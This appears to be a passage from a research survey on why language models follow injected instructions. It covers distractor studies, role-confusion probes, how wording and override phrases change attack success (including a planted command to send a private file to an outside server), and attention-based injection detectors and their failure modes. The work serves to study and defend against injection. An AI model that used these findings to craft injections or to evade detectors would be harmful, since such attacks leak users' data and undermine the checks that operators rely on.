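One proposed cause of poor retrieval from the middle of the context is the way models encode position. With rotary position embedding, the attention score between two tokens tends to fall as the distance between them grows. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) calls this decay the root cause and says softmax makes the problem worse by concentrating attention on the highest scores. Decay would favour the text nearest the question, but it can't explain by itself why models do better with the first document, which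 is furthest away, than with those in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models track order less precisely in the middle of lists, which fits the U shape better.

*MGAL* (2026), a test of long-document reading, provides some direct support for a preference for nearby text. In one task, models had to fill blanks in a document with the missing sentences. They skipped blanks near the beginning most often and blanks near the end least often. Moving the instructions reduced omissions at the corresponding place, which suggests that distance was part of the problem.

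Training also matters, since the same architecture can show a strong position effect or almost none depending on its training data. *LongCrafter* (2026) tests small models trained on different collections of long documents, again with one relevant document among 20. As the relevant document moved later in the context, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell to about 71% after training on one older collection, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell to about 40% after training on another. Both declines are the opposite of a recency effect. After training on the study's own data, both models were nearly perfect at every position.

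### Kinds of distractor

A distractor is text in the context that does not help with the task but may affect the answer. Suppose a user asks when to plant tomatoes outdoors in Norway, and the context includes a page with the answer. An unrelated page, such as one about railway timetables, would be a random distractor. A page about the best soil for Norwegian tomatoes would be a hard negative, because it is on topic but does not contain the answer. The term "hard negative" comes from research on search engines, which are especially likely to return such pages by mistake.

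An adversarially built distractor is text designed to be confusing. For *UTILMEM*, a test of long-term memory in chat assistants, Qing, Shi and Vosoughi (2026) had a language model write conversations that shared keywords with a relevant conversation but had a different subject and purpose. For the tomato question, such a conversation might be about opening a car plant in spring with seed money. The researchers did not allow these distractors to copy or contradict the relevant conversation. They report that systems often relied on the distractors even after finding the right conversations, and then gave confident but unsupported answers.

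None of these distractors gives a false answer to the question. Advice to plant tomatoes outdoors in Norway in January would be misinformation, and a model might repeat it because it treated the advice as true rather than because it retrieved the wrong text.

### How much distractors cost

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest measurement, covering seven reasoning models on 11 existing tests of document search, reasoning, tool use and alignment (such as avoiding social bias). Each of the 2,766 questions appeared in four versions: alone, with random documents, with an unrelated chat history, and with a hard negative. The document-search tests already included hard negatives. For the other tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them, and a filter removed any that changed or revealed the correct answer.

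This is how far each model's average score fell relative to its score without distractors:

| Model | Random documents | Random chat history | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.0% | 19.6% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 19.3% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 25.3% | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15.1% | 23.8% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 15.2% | 16.1% | 40.5% |
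| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 22.6% | 20.4% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.2% | 29.2% | 80.6% |

The averages are harmonic means, which give great weight to very low scores. Much of the 80.6% loss in the last row therefore comes from one tool-use test, where the model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary mean, that model's loss would be about 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's would be about 29% instead of 38.3%. These losses are still large, even though the text that causes them contains no instruction.

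The damage depended heavily on the task. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 87.3 to 37.4 on a test that combines facts from several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. A maths problem contains everything needed to solve it, so the model has less to look up. On a test of social bias, hard negatives lowered the same model's score from 94.0 to 60.5, while random documents lowered it only to 90.0. Lee and colleagues report both results but cite the larger drop as evidence that random text can make a model misaligned.

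Longer reasoning did not protect the models from distractors. Lee and colleagues generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length. Without distractors, the longer answers were more accurate on some tests and less accurate on others. With hard negatives, they were less accurate on every test in the comparison. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that reasoning reduces position effects. Both can be true if reasoning helps a model compare documents but also gives it more chances to build on a misleading one. The extra length may also be a result of confusion rather than a cause of errors. Giving the models tools raised their scores on clean inputs but lowered them when distractors were present.

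In a separate test, Lee and colleagues varied the order of the distractor and the question. An unrelated chat history did the most harm when it came after the question, because models tended to answer the last message. The researchers therefore recommend putting the question last, which is also a common defence against injection. However, they show the results only in a chart and also report losses when random documents or hard negatives came before the question, so their advice is clearly supported only for chat histories.

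### Separating length, position and similarity

Adding a document to a context lengthens the context, may move the answer further from the question, and may introduce text that resembles the answer. If all three change together, an experiment can't show which one lowered the score, or whether a developer should shorten the context, reorder it or select documents more carefully.

Researchers sometimes test the effect of context length by cutting out the middle of a prompt, but *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) shows that this can lower a model's score by removing facts it needs, even if the shorter length does no harm. The paper uses BABILong, a benchmark that hides a few simple facts in the text of books. When Arjmandi cut the prompts to a quarter of their length this way, GPT-5.5's score fell by 61 points, but fewer than 1% of the prompts still contained all the facts the model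 needed. When Arjmandi kept the facts and removed only the surrounding text, the score rose by 2 points, which was within chance.

Models also varied in how much irrelevant text affected them in the corrected test. Removing that text raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 10 points and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 8, but barely changed the scores of the two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

*Lost in the Noise* has a similar weakness, because its distractors differ in length as well as topic. Most run to more than 12,000 tokens, and the chat histories are the longest. The table above therefore can't show how much of the damage from hard negatives comes from their similarity to the question. Lee and colleagues partly address this by comparing mixtures of distractors of equal total length. The mixtures that included hard negatives did more harm than the one without them.

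Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, designed a cleaner comparison. They took 270 questions about long real documents and added either two or four other documents to the context. Some were hard negatives, which a language model and then a person had checked to make sure that they did not contain the answer. The random distractors were hard negatives from other questions, so both kinds came from the same pool of documents, each between 10 and 40 pages long. The position of the source document was also the same for every model. These are the shares of correct answers:

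| Documents added | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Two random | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Two hard negatives | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| Four random | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Four hard negatives | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |

Two hard negatives lowered gpt-5-mini's score by 3.0 points more than two random documents did, and four lowered it by 4.1 points more than four random documents did. These differences are about 8 and 11 questions out of 270, and they are statistically significant only when combined (p = 0.016). For gemini-3.5-flash, four hard negatives did slightly less harm than four random documents. For Grok-4.3, hard negatives did more harm than random documents only when there were four. Luo and colleagues ran each test once and describe the result as directional.

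The contexts were also only approximately matched in length. Those with hard negatives had about 11% more characters than those with random documents when two documents were added, and about 6% more when four were added. That probably explains little of the gap for gpt-5-mini, since adding two whole random documents did not lower its score. Even so, the effect of similarity is far smaller here than *Lost in the Noise* might suggest. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Luo and colleagues used real documents, whereas many of the hard negatives in *Lost in the Noise* were written by a model to make the problem harder.

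Another possible reason for the difference is density, meaning how much of the context competes with the answer. A 30-page report on the right topic may contain only a few sentences that resemble the one the user needs. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, tested density directly with contexts built from invented biographies. For a question about one person's hobby, for example, they could control how many other biographies mentioned a hobby. They varied this density and the answer's position while keeping the context length fixed.

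Accuracy fell steeply as density rose, even though the context did not get longer. The model also did worse when the answer was in the middle, but mainly on the harder of two tasks, calculating the difference between two people's ages. The dip was less evident on the easier task, finding a fact in first-person biographies. These results are the most direct evidence that competition matters separately from length, and that position matters more when the task is difficult. However, they come from a single 7-billion-parameter model, and the study presents them only as a colour-coded chart.

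Yang and colleagues also found that a fact is easier to retrieve when it differs from the surrounding text. When they moved the biographies needed for an answer from among other biographies into a collection of essays, the model did 7.9% better on the simplest task and up to 88.9% better when it had to retrieve many facts. Many popular tests also hide a fact in unrelated text, so they probably overestimate how well models find information among similar documents.

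### When the question and the answer share no words

Most of these tests let a model find the answer partly by matching words. A question about Ann's hobby contains the name "Ann", and so does the relevant sentence. NoLiMa, a benchmark that Modarressi and colleagues published in 2025, removes this help by using questions that share no keywords with the relevant sentence. For example, a text might mention that Ann lives beside the Louvre, while the question asks who lives in Paris. The model has to connect the Louvre with Paris before it can recognise the sentence as relevant.

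Under the mechanisms described in the previous section, a search that starts from the word "Paris" finds no match in the sentence that holds the answer. That sentence's position doesn't help, because the question doesn't refer to order. An irrelevant sentence that mentions Paris is an exact match, so overlapping words can lead the model away from the answer as well as towards it.

Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues (2026), in *UNREAL*, ran NoLiMa on Nemotron-3-Nano, an open model from Nvidia. With the full context of 128,000 tokens, the model answered only 1.0% of the questions correctly. The researchers then used the model's internal states to rank short passages by relevance, and gave it only the highest-ranked ones. Accuracy rose to 24.8%, so the model could answer some of the questions once most of the competing text was gone.

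This experiment cannot separate the effect of distractors from that of length, because selecting passages reduces both. But a further test suggests that the extra passages themselves lower accuracy. When Kinderman and colleagues selected more passages, accuracy rose at first, because the right one was more likely to be included. It then fell, even though the right passage was included more often.

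### From wrong answers to unwanted actions

This evidence supports the second premise for question answering. Text that should be irrelevant can lower accuracy, especially when it resembles the task and there is a lot of it. The support is weaker for unrelated text in strong recent models, where it often has almost no effect. Position on its own has also become a poor predictor of errors, since it can make no difference to a model's accuracy in one context and sharply reduce it in another.

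A drop in accuracy doesn't show that an injection succeeded, however. Suppose a planted paragraph lowers an assistant's accuracy from 90% to 60%. The extra errors might be guesses, refusals or facts from the wrong document, and the assistant might never follow the paragraph's instructions. Most distractor studies count wrong answers without recording where each one came from, so their results don't measure how often attacks succeed.

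Distractors can make a model either more or less likely to refuse harmful requests. Lee and colleagues added random documents to requests for harmful content that used known jailbreaking methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average refusal rate rose from 38.1% to 49.0%, while gpt-oss-120b's fell from 82.3% to 75.9%. Jailbreaks are not injections, but the result shows that a model that loses accuracy among distractors may still become harder to misuse.

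The flower sentence in the tomato article also competes in a different way. It doesn't do harm by keeping the model from using the right answer, as a distractor does, and it isn't helped by similarity to what the user wants, as a hard negative is.

Two of the experiments come closer to prompt injection. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested often gave the answer to a neighbouring maths problem, and those in *Lost in the Noise* tended to reply to the last message of an unrelated chat. In both cases the model seems to have done a different task from the one it was given, although nobody had written the distracting text to mislead it. The text the models responded to was a question or a message, so they may have failed to identify which text set their task as well as which text was relevant to it.

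## Why a model may take injected text for an instruction

The third premise is that an injected instruction competes the way a misleading fact does, but the model must also treat the instruction as having authority to direct its work. A model that carries out a planted request might have mistaken it for the user's own words, which would be a failure of perception. Or it might have correctly identified the request as coming from a web page and followed it anyway, which would be a failure to follow the ranking of sources.

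Whether a line of text is an instruction depends on the request. A line about sending a completed report, for example, can be a command under one request and only content under another. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) therefore gives each message $m$ in a context $C$ two components. The instruction component $\psi_I(m, C)$ is the behaviour that the message calls for, and the data component $\psi_D(m, C)$ is the content that the model processes without acting on it. On this account, an indirect injection requires the model to make two errors. It must read an instruction into untrusted content and let that instruction override or compete with a higher-ranking one.

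### How a role probe works

Ye and colleagues argue that a model follows injected text because it misperceives who wrote it. In their account, which they call role confusion, the model infers the writer mainly from how the text sounds, so text that sounds like the user gets the user's authority. To test this, they had to measure which role a model assigns to each token.

Ordinary conversations make poor training data for such a probe because style and tag always go together in them. A user's message sits under a user tag and reads like a request, so a classifier could label it correctly by recognising the request and ignoring the tag. Ye and colleagues used plain web text instead. For each model, they took 250 passages and placed each one under system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags in turn. Because the wording stayed the same, the probe could distinguish the five versions only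 by the effect of the tag. They also added filler so that a token's position would not reveal its role, and they excluded the tag tokens themselves.

At each layer, the probe turns a token's residual-stream vector $h_t$ into a probability for each role $r$:

$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h_t + b_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'} \cdot h_t + b_{r'})}$$

Training sets the vector $w_r$ and the number $b_r$ for each role. Ye and colleagues call $P(\text{user} \mid h_t)$ the token's "Userness". We call this the "user score", and we call the equivalent probabilities for the system and tool roles the "system score" and "tool score".

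They first tried the probe on a chat about growing tomatoes, using gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the replies. The probe therefore worked on conversations, although it had not been trained on any. When they deleted all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the entire chat under a user tag, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. The style of the text had moved the model's internal state in the same direction as a tag would.

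### When style and tag disagree

An indirect injection sets style against tag, because a request that sounds like a user arrives as tool output. Ye and colleagues reproduced this conflict with 200 real conversations, which they placed first under the correct tags and then entirely under a tool tag. These are the average scores for the text that users had written:

| Model | User score, user tag | User score, tool tag | Tool score, tool tag |
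|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The user score dropped by only 3 to 12 points under a tool tag, whereas it would have dropped to almost nothing if the tag alone determined it. Text in the style of an assistant was even less sensitive to the tag, keeping an assistant score of 85 to 98%.

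These figures probably exaggerate what happens in a real attack, where a short request sits inside a long page that does not sound like a user. In a separate set of 100 attacks on an agent, the planted command looked only somewhat more like the user's text than like tool output, with an average user score of 51% and a tool score of about 33%.

It is also somewhat unclear what the probe measures. Style never varied during training, so the probe could have learned to use a direction in the model's internal state that style also affects. The model might represent the tag more cleanly in another direction that the probe doesn't use. Ye and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that style and tag share a feature only up to overlapping projections. The scores show that style can imitate the trace of a tag, but they don't quite show that the model has lost the information about the tag.

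The probes cover four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and none of the leading commercial models.

### From role scores to obedience

A misleading trace matters only if the model acts on it. To test whether the model does, Ye and colleagues asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page containing a command to send a private file to an outside server. They placed the same command in 212 frames, which varied the formatting around it and its apparent source. They measured the user score of the command, excluding the frame, and ran 1,000 attempts.

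The agent obeyed in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% in the group with the highest, and the rate rose almost steadily in between. Frames that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score, so merely claiming that the command came from the user changed the model's internal state.

The user score may have risen with success only because those frames were more persuasive. To check this, Ye and colleagues ran a logistic regression that accounts for the role each frame declared. The user score still predicted success, with a coefficient of 6.01 (standard error 1.30). Among frames that declare the same role, a user score 10 points higher is associated with about 1.8 times the odds of success, since $e^{0.601} \approx 1.8$. Declared role alone therefore doesn't explain the link, though frames with the same declared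 role still differ in other ways. In an experiment that changed only the style, an attack using text that imitates a model's own reasoning succeeded 61% of the time on average, but only 10% of the time after the researchers rewrote the same argument in a different style.

Role confusion does not guarantee obedience, however. In an earlier test with ordinary injected commands, gpt-oss-20b obeyed in 26% of attempts, while the other models in the study obeyed in at most 2%. One of those models, gpt-oss-120b, hardly distinguishes user-style text under a tool tag from the same text under a user tag, so something other than correct perception of the source must be protecting it from ordinary injections.

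Ye and colleagues suggest that this protection comes from memorisation. A model may refuse to send out a private file because it learned in training that such requests are usually attacks, rather than because it noticed that the request came from a web page. Such protection would fail against unfamiliar attacks. It also wouldn't stop a model from following the flower sentence in the tomato article, which asks for something harmless and doesn't resemble any known attack.

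### System text and position

Position also affects the role scores. System messages normally come first, and gpt-oss-20b seems to have learned to recognise system text by its position. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a tagged system message about 100 tokens from the start. The untagged text at the very start had a system score of nearly 100%, and the score then fell almost continuously. The tagged system message scored about 5%, about the same as the untagged text just before it. Even when the system message came first, its score fell quickly from one token to the next.

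The probe's training examples had no link between role and position, so the model must have made the connection that produced this pattern. The position of an instruction may therefore affect whose instruction it seems to be, as well as how easily the model finds it. The evidence on factual retrieval does not capture the first effect, because it shows only that position affects how easily the model finds a fact.

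An outsider can rarely exploit this directly, because the developer's message already occupies the start of the context. It is more likely to weaken the developer's own rules. The model may no longer recognize rules near the end of a long system message as system text, which would give them less authority over whatever the agent reads later. Ye and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why system messages lose priority as they get longer.

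They also tested whether the scores predict which instruction wins. In 160 conflicts between a system message and a user message, they used the ratio of the system score to the user score to predict whether the user would prevail. The prediction had an AUROC of 0.74, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen conflict the user won above a randomly chosen one the user lost, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A prediction from the number of tokens alone had an AUROC of 0.59. The role scores therefore provide some information that length does not, but they leave many of the conflicts unexplained.

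All of these position results come from gpt-oss-20b, and behaviour in other models suggests that they may not generalise. Laddha and colleagues found that in all 24 of their Qwen configurations, an operator's instruction that came first in the system message lost most of its conflicts with a later instruction. If early text always had the authority of system text, the operator's instruction should usually have won. In the two gpt-oss models, it did win most of the conflicts when the model acted at all.

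The same study isolates the effect of the tag by placing identical text first in the context, either as a genuine system message or as a user message with a plain-text label naming the operator. When the task was to choose a tool or a file, the text won less often as a genuine system message in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 percentage points. This result agrees with Ye and colleagues' claim that a tag can be weaker than it should be, but it does not show that the models misread the tag. They may have read it correctly and given it little weight.

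### Studies that change only the wording

If models judge the source of text by how it sounds, rewording a request should change how often they follow it, even when its goal and position stay the same. Several studies have tested this, though they were designed to answer other questions and measured the models' behaviour but not their internals.

The earliest concerns relevance to the task. In 2023, Li, Peng and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, gave eight models a question and a search result with a planted request at the end. The request was either a second question that the search result could answer or an unrelated task, such as writing a poem. They measured the proportional loss of accuracy on the user's question:

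$$\text{performance drop rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy without injection} - \text{accuracy with injection}}{\text{accuracy without injection}}$$

Most of the models lost more accuracy to the related question than to the unrelated task. Hard negatives, which are on-topic distractors, similarly do more damage than random text, so this result gives the third premise some support. But the measure covers only accuracy on the user's question, so a model that wrote the poem and also answered correctly would show no loss. The planted requests also differed in form, since the related ones were always questions.

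AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents handle email, banking, travel and workplace chat, provides a more direct measurement. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, counted how often GPT-4o achieved the attacker's goal. They found large differences between four phrasings of the same requests. They then varied only the names by which the planted message addressed the model and referred to the user:

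| Names in the planted message | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No names | 45.8% |
| Correct user and model | 47.7% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% |

Correct names raised the success rate by only 2 points, while a wrong name roughly halved it. Role confusion is a natural explanation, because a message with the wrong name sounds less like one from this user to this model. The model might also have treated the mistake as a sign of fraud, or concluded that the message was for someone else. Behaviour alone can't distinguish these explanations. The results also come from GPT-4o, which is several generations old.

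In the 2023 study, Li and colleagues found that phrases explicitly telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions did the most harm to the three models that otherwise resisted injection best, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, and hardly affected the weakest ones.

Three years later, Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, found the opposite in a commercial model called Jev. Jev does not write text. It receives a fixed set of possible actions and returns a probability for each. Wu and Lim gave it 510 cases in which a tool result contained a planted request, with the attacker's target among three available actions. In a first test, the plain request raised the target's probability by 0.043 on average, but Jev selected the target in only 1.8% of cases. They then ran each case five times with different wordings and compared the target's probability:

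| Change in wording | Change in the attacker's probability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Override phrase added | −0.032 | −0.060 to −0.014 |
| Marker of importance added | −0.006 | −0.010 to −0.001 |
| Request reworded in a natural, conversational style | −0.006 | −0.013 to −0.001 |
| Claim of direct relevance added (compared with a neutral introduction) | +0.003 | 0.001 to 0.005 |

Jev chose the attacker's action in 51 of 2,550 runs with the plain request and in none with the override phrase. In most cases the phrase changed the probability of that choice very little, and a minority of large drops produced the average. One goal, involving the dispatch of emergency services, had an outsized influence on the results, but the override phrase still lowered the probability by 0.020 when that goal is excluded.

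Claiming relevance had only a small effect. Wu and Lim had decided in advance that a change below 0.02 would not matter in practice, and a weaker claim of relevance slightly lowered the probability. The requests in this test only asserted a connection to the material around them, whereas the related questions in the 2023 study were about the same page, so claiming relevance may not substitute for being relevant. The results may not carry over to models that write text, since Jev works so differently.

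*Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) shows that an override phrase can have opposite effects even within one company's models. The study used instructions hidden in invisible characters and compared an override phrase with harmless framing. The phrase reduced compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% in Claude Opus and from 11.8% to 6.1% in GPT-5.2, but raised it from 43.7% to 59.6% in Claude Sonnet. In Claude Haiku, the difference was not statistically significant.

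Role confusion alone does not predict this pattern, because an override phrase doesn't obviously make a request sound less like the user. More likely, some developers have trained their models to treat such phrases as a sign of an attack, so an instruction that resembles a known attack may do worse. That would be memorisation of the kind that Ye and colleagues describe. It has no clear parallel among misleading facts, since a wrong date competes better when it resembles the right one. If this explanation is right, a wording that worked on one model may backfire on another, even if the attacker puts it in the same place.

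### Misreading the source or obeying it anyway

Cases where a model plainly noticed the problem could support the view that models perceive the source and obey anyway. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, report a finding by Dong and colleagues, who examined 634 steps in which an agent running on Qwen3-8B had read an injection and an internal probe had flagged it. In 47.0% of these steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. In another 30.9%, it did not discuss the risk at all. The finding shows that recognising a danger often has no effect on what a model does next, but 47.0% is not a rate of knowing obedience, because a model can fail to take defensive action without carrying out the injection.

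Gupta and Tembey's own experiment compares internal signals in attacks that worked and attacks that failed. They used 2,000 injections for each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, and the same 1,000 harmless inputs. For each signal, they calculated how well it separated successful attacks from harmless inputs, and then did the same for failed attacks. Their role probe gave a system score instead of a user score. Leaving aside a measure of attention, these are the AUROC values:

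| Signal | Qwen: successful | Qwen: failed | Gemma: successful | Gemma: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe (system score) | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield, trained to detect injections | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens, which looks for attack-related concepts | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Dong and colleagues' exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

The role probe responded more strongly to the attacks that succeeded, as the role-confusion account predicts, while PIShield and J-Lens responded more strongly to those that failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model can be aware of an injection in two senses. It may recognise the text as suspicious, which helps it resist, or the text may already be shaping its response. A blatant attack would be easy to recognise and therefore to reject.

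The exposure probe does not fit this division neatly. It was trained to detect whether the agent had read an injection, yet it responded more strongly to successful attacks. The successful and failed attacks were also worded differently, so the signals may partly reflect the text rather than how the model treated it. The researchers had replaced some failed attacks with stronger variants, which makes the groups even less comparable. They describe the study as an early indication.

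Probes that detect injections also have a more basic weakness in how they are trained. According to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), researchers usually train them to separate the moment when an agent reads an injection from other moments in the same run. Those moments also differ in when they occur and in how much text the agent has just read, so a probe may learn those differences instead of the injection. In tests on six open models, probes trained this way raised false alarms on most of the harmless cases that resembled the attacks or matched them in everything but the injection. A high score on such a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model has recognised an injection. This problem affects the 47.0% figure less, because that figure depends on the model explicitly acknowledging the risk.

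*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* shows that attacks are detectable long before the layers that affect compliance, but the early signal is superficial and seems to reflect suspicious words rather than an attempted attack. When the researchers altered the spelling of the attacks, a classifier at the first layer of Qwen3-4B caught only 13.3% of them, while one at layer 24 caught them all. Early detection is therefore not clear evidence that the model recognises an attack and obeys it anyway.

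In a further test, the same study kept the text fixed and changed the model's internal state. The researchers took prompts that Qwen3-4B sometimes complied with and sometimes refused, and replaced its state at layer 24 with an average from runs in which it had resisted. The chance of refusal rose from 57% to 93%. An average from runs in which it had complied left the chance almost unchanged, at 54%. The text therefore does not fully determine the model's response, and a later stage of processing can change whether it complies.

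Most of those attacks were direct, though, meaning that the request came from the user and there was no web page for the model to confuse with the user. On a larger set of 600 indirect injections, replacing the state with an average from that set's own resistant runs produced refusals in 43.3% of cases, but using a random vector of the same size produced the same rate. The effect was also weaker in models that reason before answering and in agents, which are the systems of most interest here.

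Conflicts between system and user messages offer a cleaner comparison, because both sources are legitimate and neither text needs to look hostile. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of such conflicts, even though its internal state contained a readable signal about how the conflict should be resolved. When the researchers pushed the state at layer 12 along directions derived from that signal, compliance with the system message rose from 13.2% to 53.0%.

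That result favours disobedience over misperception, but steering experiments are easy to misread. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) reports that steering a model towards obeying the system message instead made it more willing to follow instructions in general. Balp-Straffon and colleagues report "genuine" system compliance, so they appear to have guarded against this. They also found that the directions that best separated the two outcomes were mostly poor at changing behaviour. A probe can therefore read a property accurately from a direction that the model barely uses, so the role probes also call for caution.

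Some models can also tell planted text from their own without relying on a tag. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers put words into a Claude model's reply and then ask about them, the model typically says it did not intend them, even though the words are tagged as the assistant's own. However, a word that makes no sense in context is easier to recognize as planted than a plausible request, and the test covers text attributed to the model, not text that imitates the user.

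The two explanations are compatible, and the evidence fits a mixture of them. A model can recognise a request as risky and still represent it as the user's, because risk and source are different properties. Most of the evidence that a model recognises an injection and follows it anyway is about risk, while the role probes are about source. Which explanation applies matters for defence, because training a model to respect tags is a different task if it barely registers them than if it registers them but gives them too little weight.

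The third premise is therefore partly supported. Like a misleading fact, a planted instruction seems to have more influence when it is really relevant to the task, and its influence depends on how it resembles the text the model should be using. But the model must also treat it as something to act on, and may reject it for sounding like an attack. Ye and colleagues changed the role scores by changing the text, so it is still unclear whether the scores themselves affect behaviour. A stricter test would leave the planted request unchanged, alter only the model's internal representation of who wrote it, and count how often the model still obeys.

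## How attention moves from the user's request to injected text

An injected instruction can affect the output only through attention, and any attention that a head gives the flower sentence in the tomato article is unavailable for the user's request. Researchers have observed attention shifting from the request to injected text during attacks and have based detectors and defences on this shift, but showing that the shift causes the model to obey the injected text is harder.

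### The distraction effect

In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) measured attention from the last token of the input, because the model computes the first word of its answer from that token's vector. For each head, they added up the weights on the trusted instruction's tokens. When the accompanying data contained an injected instruction, certain heads in Llama-3-8B gave much less weight to the trusted instruction and more to the injected text. This shift, which they call the distraction effect, was stronger for the types of attack that succeeded more often.

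Their detector, Attention Tracker, uses only the heads that show the effect most reliably. To find them, the researchers took 30 sentences written by GPT-4 and made a second copy of each with a simple injected instruction at the end. For each head, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its attention to the trusted instruction in both sets. They kept the head if

$$(\mu_{\text{clean}} - k\sigma_{\text{clean}}) - (\mu_{\text{attack}} + k\sigma_{\text{attack}}) > 0$$

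with *k* set to 4. Suppose one head's attention averages 0.60 on clean inputs and 0.20 under attack, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.03. The result is 0.44 − 0.32 = 0.12, so the head qualifies. If the clean standard deviation were 0.08, the result would be 0.28 − 0.32 = −0.04, and the head would fail despite the same gap between its averages. In Llama-3-8B, only 0.3% of heads qualified, or about three out of 1,024.

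The focus score is the selected heads' average attention to the trusted instruction. If three heads put weights of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.48 on the request to summarise the tomato article, the score is 0.55. If the weights fall to 0.30, 0.21 and 0.24 when the page contains the flower sentence, the score is 0.25, and a detector with a threshold of 0.40 would flag the page.

The detector's AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00 on two sets of short texts and five models with up to 9 billion parameters. On one of these sets, Llama-3-8B's AUROC was 0.986 with the selected heads but only 0.821 with all heads.

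### Detection in agents

Agents read much longer and more varied text than the original tests contained. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested Attention Tracker on the same five models with three sets of attacks on agents or email assistants. They followed the detector's public code, which computes the score slightly differently from the 2024 paper. The code divides attention to the instruction by attention to the instruction and data combined, which excludes attention to formatting tokens.

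They also built an alternative, AttnDA, which replaces the simple average with a trained classifier. It gives every head *h* a weight based on how its focus score changes under attack:

$$w_h = \frac{\mu_h^{\text{attack}} - \mu_h^{\text{clean}}}{v_h^{\text{clean}} + v_h^{\text{attack}}}$$

Here *v* is the variance, and the formula omits a small correction that keeps the weights stable. AttnDA multiplies each head's focus score by its weight and sums the results. A head that changes consistently under attack therefore counts for more than an erratic one, and the classifier can also use heads whose attention to the instruction rises.

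These are the average AUROC values. The detectors learned either from synthetic sentences, as in the original method, or from examples in the same collection as the test:

| Test set | Attention Tracker, synthetic | AttnDA, synthetic | Attention Tracker, same collection | AttnDA, same collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short texts) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
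| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

On AgentDojo, the original detector was barely better than chance. Its focus scores for clean and attacked inputs largely overlapped, which Kawasaki and Lee attribute to the length and structure of tool outputs. Hung and colleagues had found that adding data had little effect on the score, but they tested much simpler texts.

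AttnDA's AUROC of 0.94 on AgentDojo warrants caution because the set had only 51 examples, and AttnDA scored at most 0.65 there when trained on any of the other collections. It may have learned features of AgentDojo's tasks along with the signs of an attack.

Not every head shifts attention away from the user's request during an attack. In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of heads attended more to the request under attack in AgentDojo, but almost none did so on the short texts or the emails. Attention Tracker discards such heads, which may explain some of its failures. However, the direction of the shift was unstable for about a quarter of heads when the researchers resampled the small training set.

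Running either detector also takes extra memory, because standard fast implementations of attention don't keep the weights. At 2,048 tokens, peak memory rose from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, though Kawasaki and Lee expect storing only the last token's weights to reduce this.

An operator can't predict the number of false alarms from an AUROC, because that number depends on the threshold. *LongPIBench* (2026) measures false alarms and missed attacks for Attention Tracker and several other detectors on long documents cut into segments. With larger segments, most detectors raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks, and none achieved a good balance at any size. *AttnTrace* (2025) proposes using attention to find the three most influential texts in a long context, then running Attention Tracker or another detector on only those texts.

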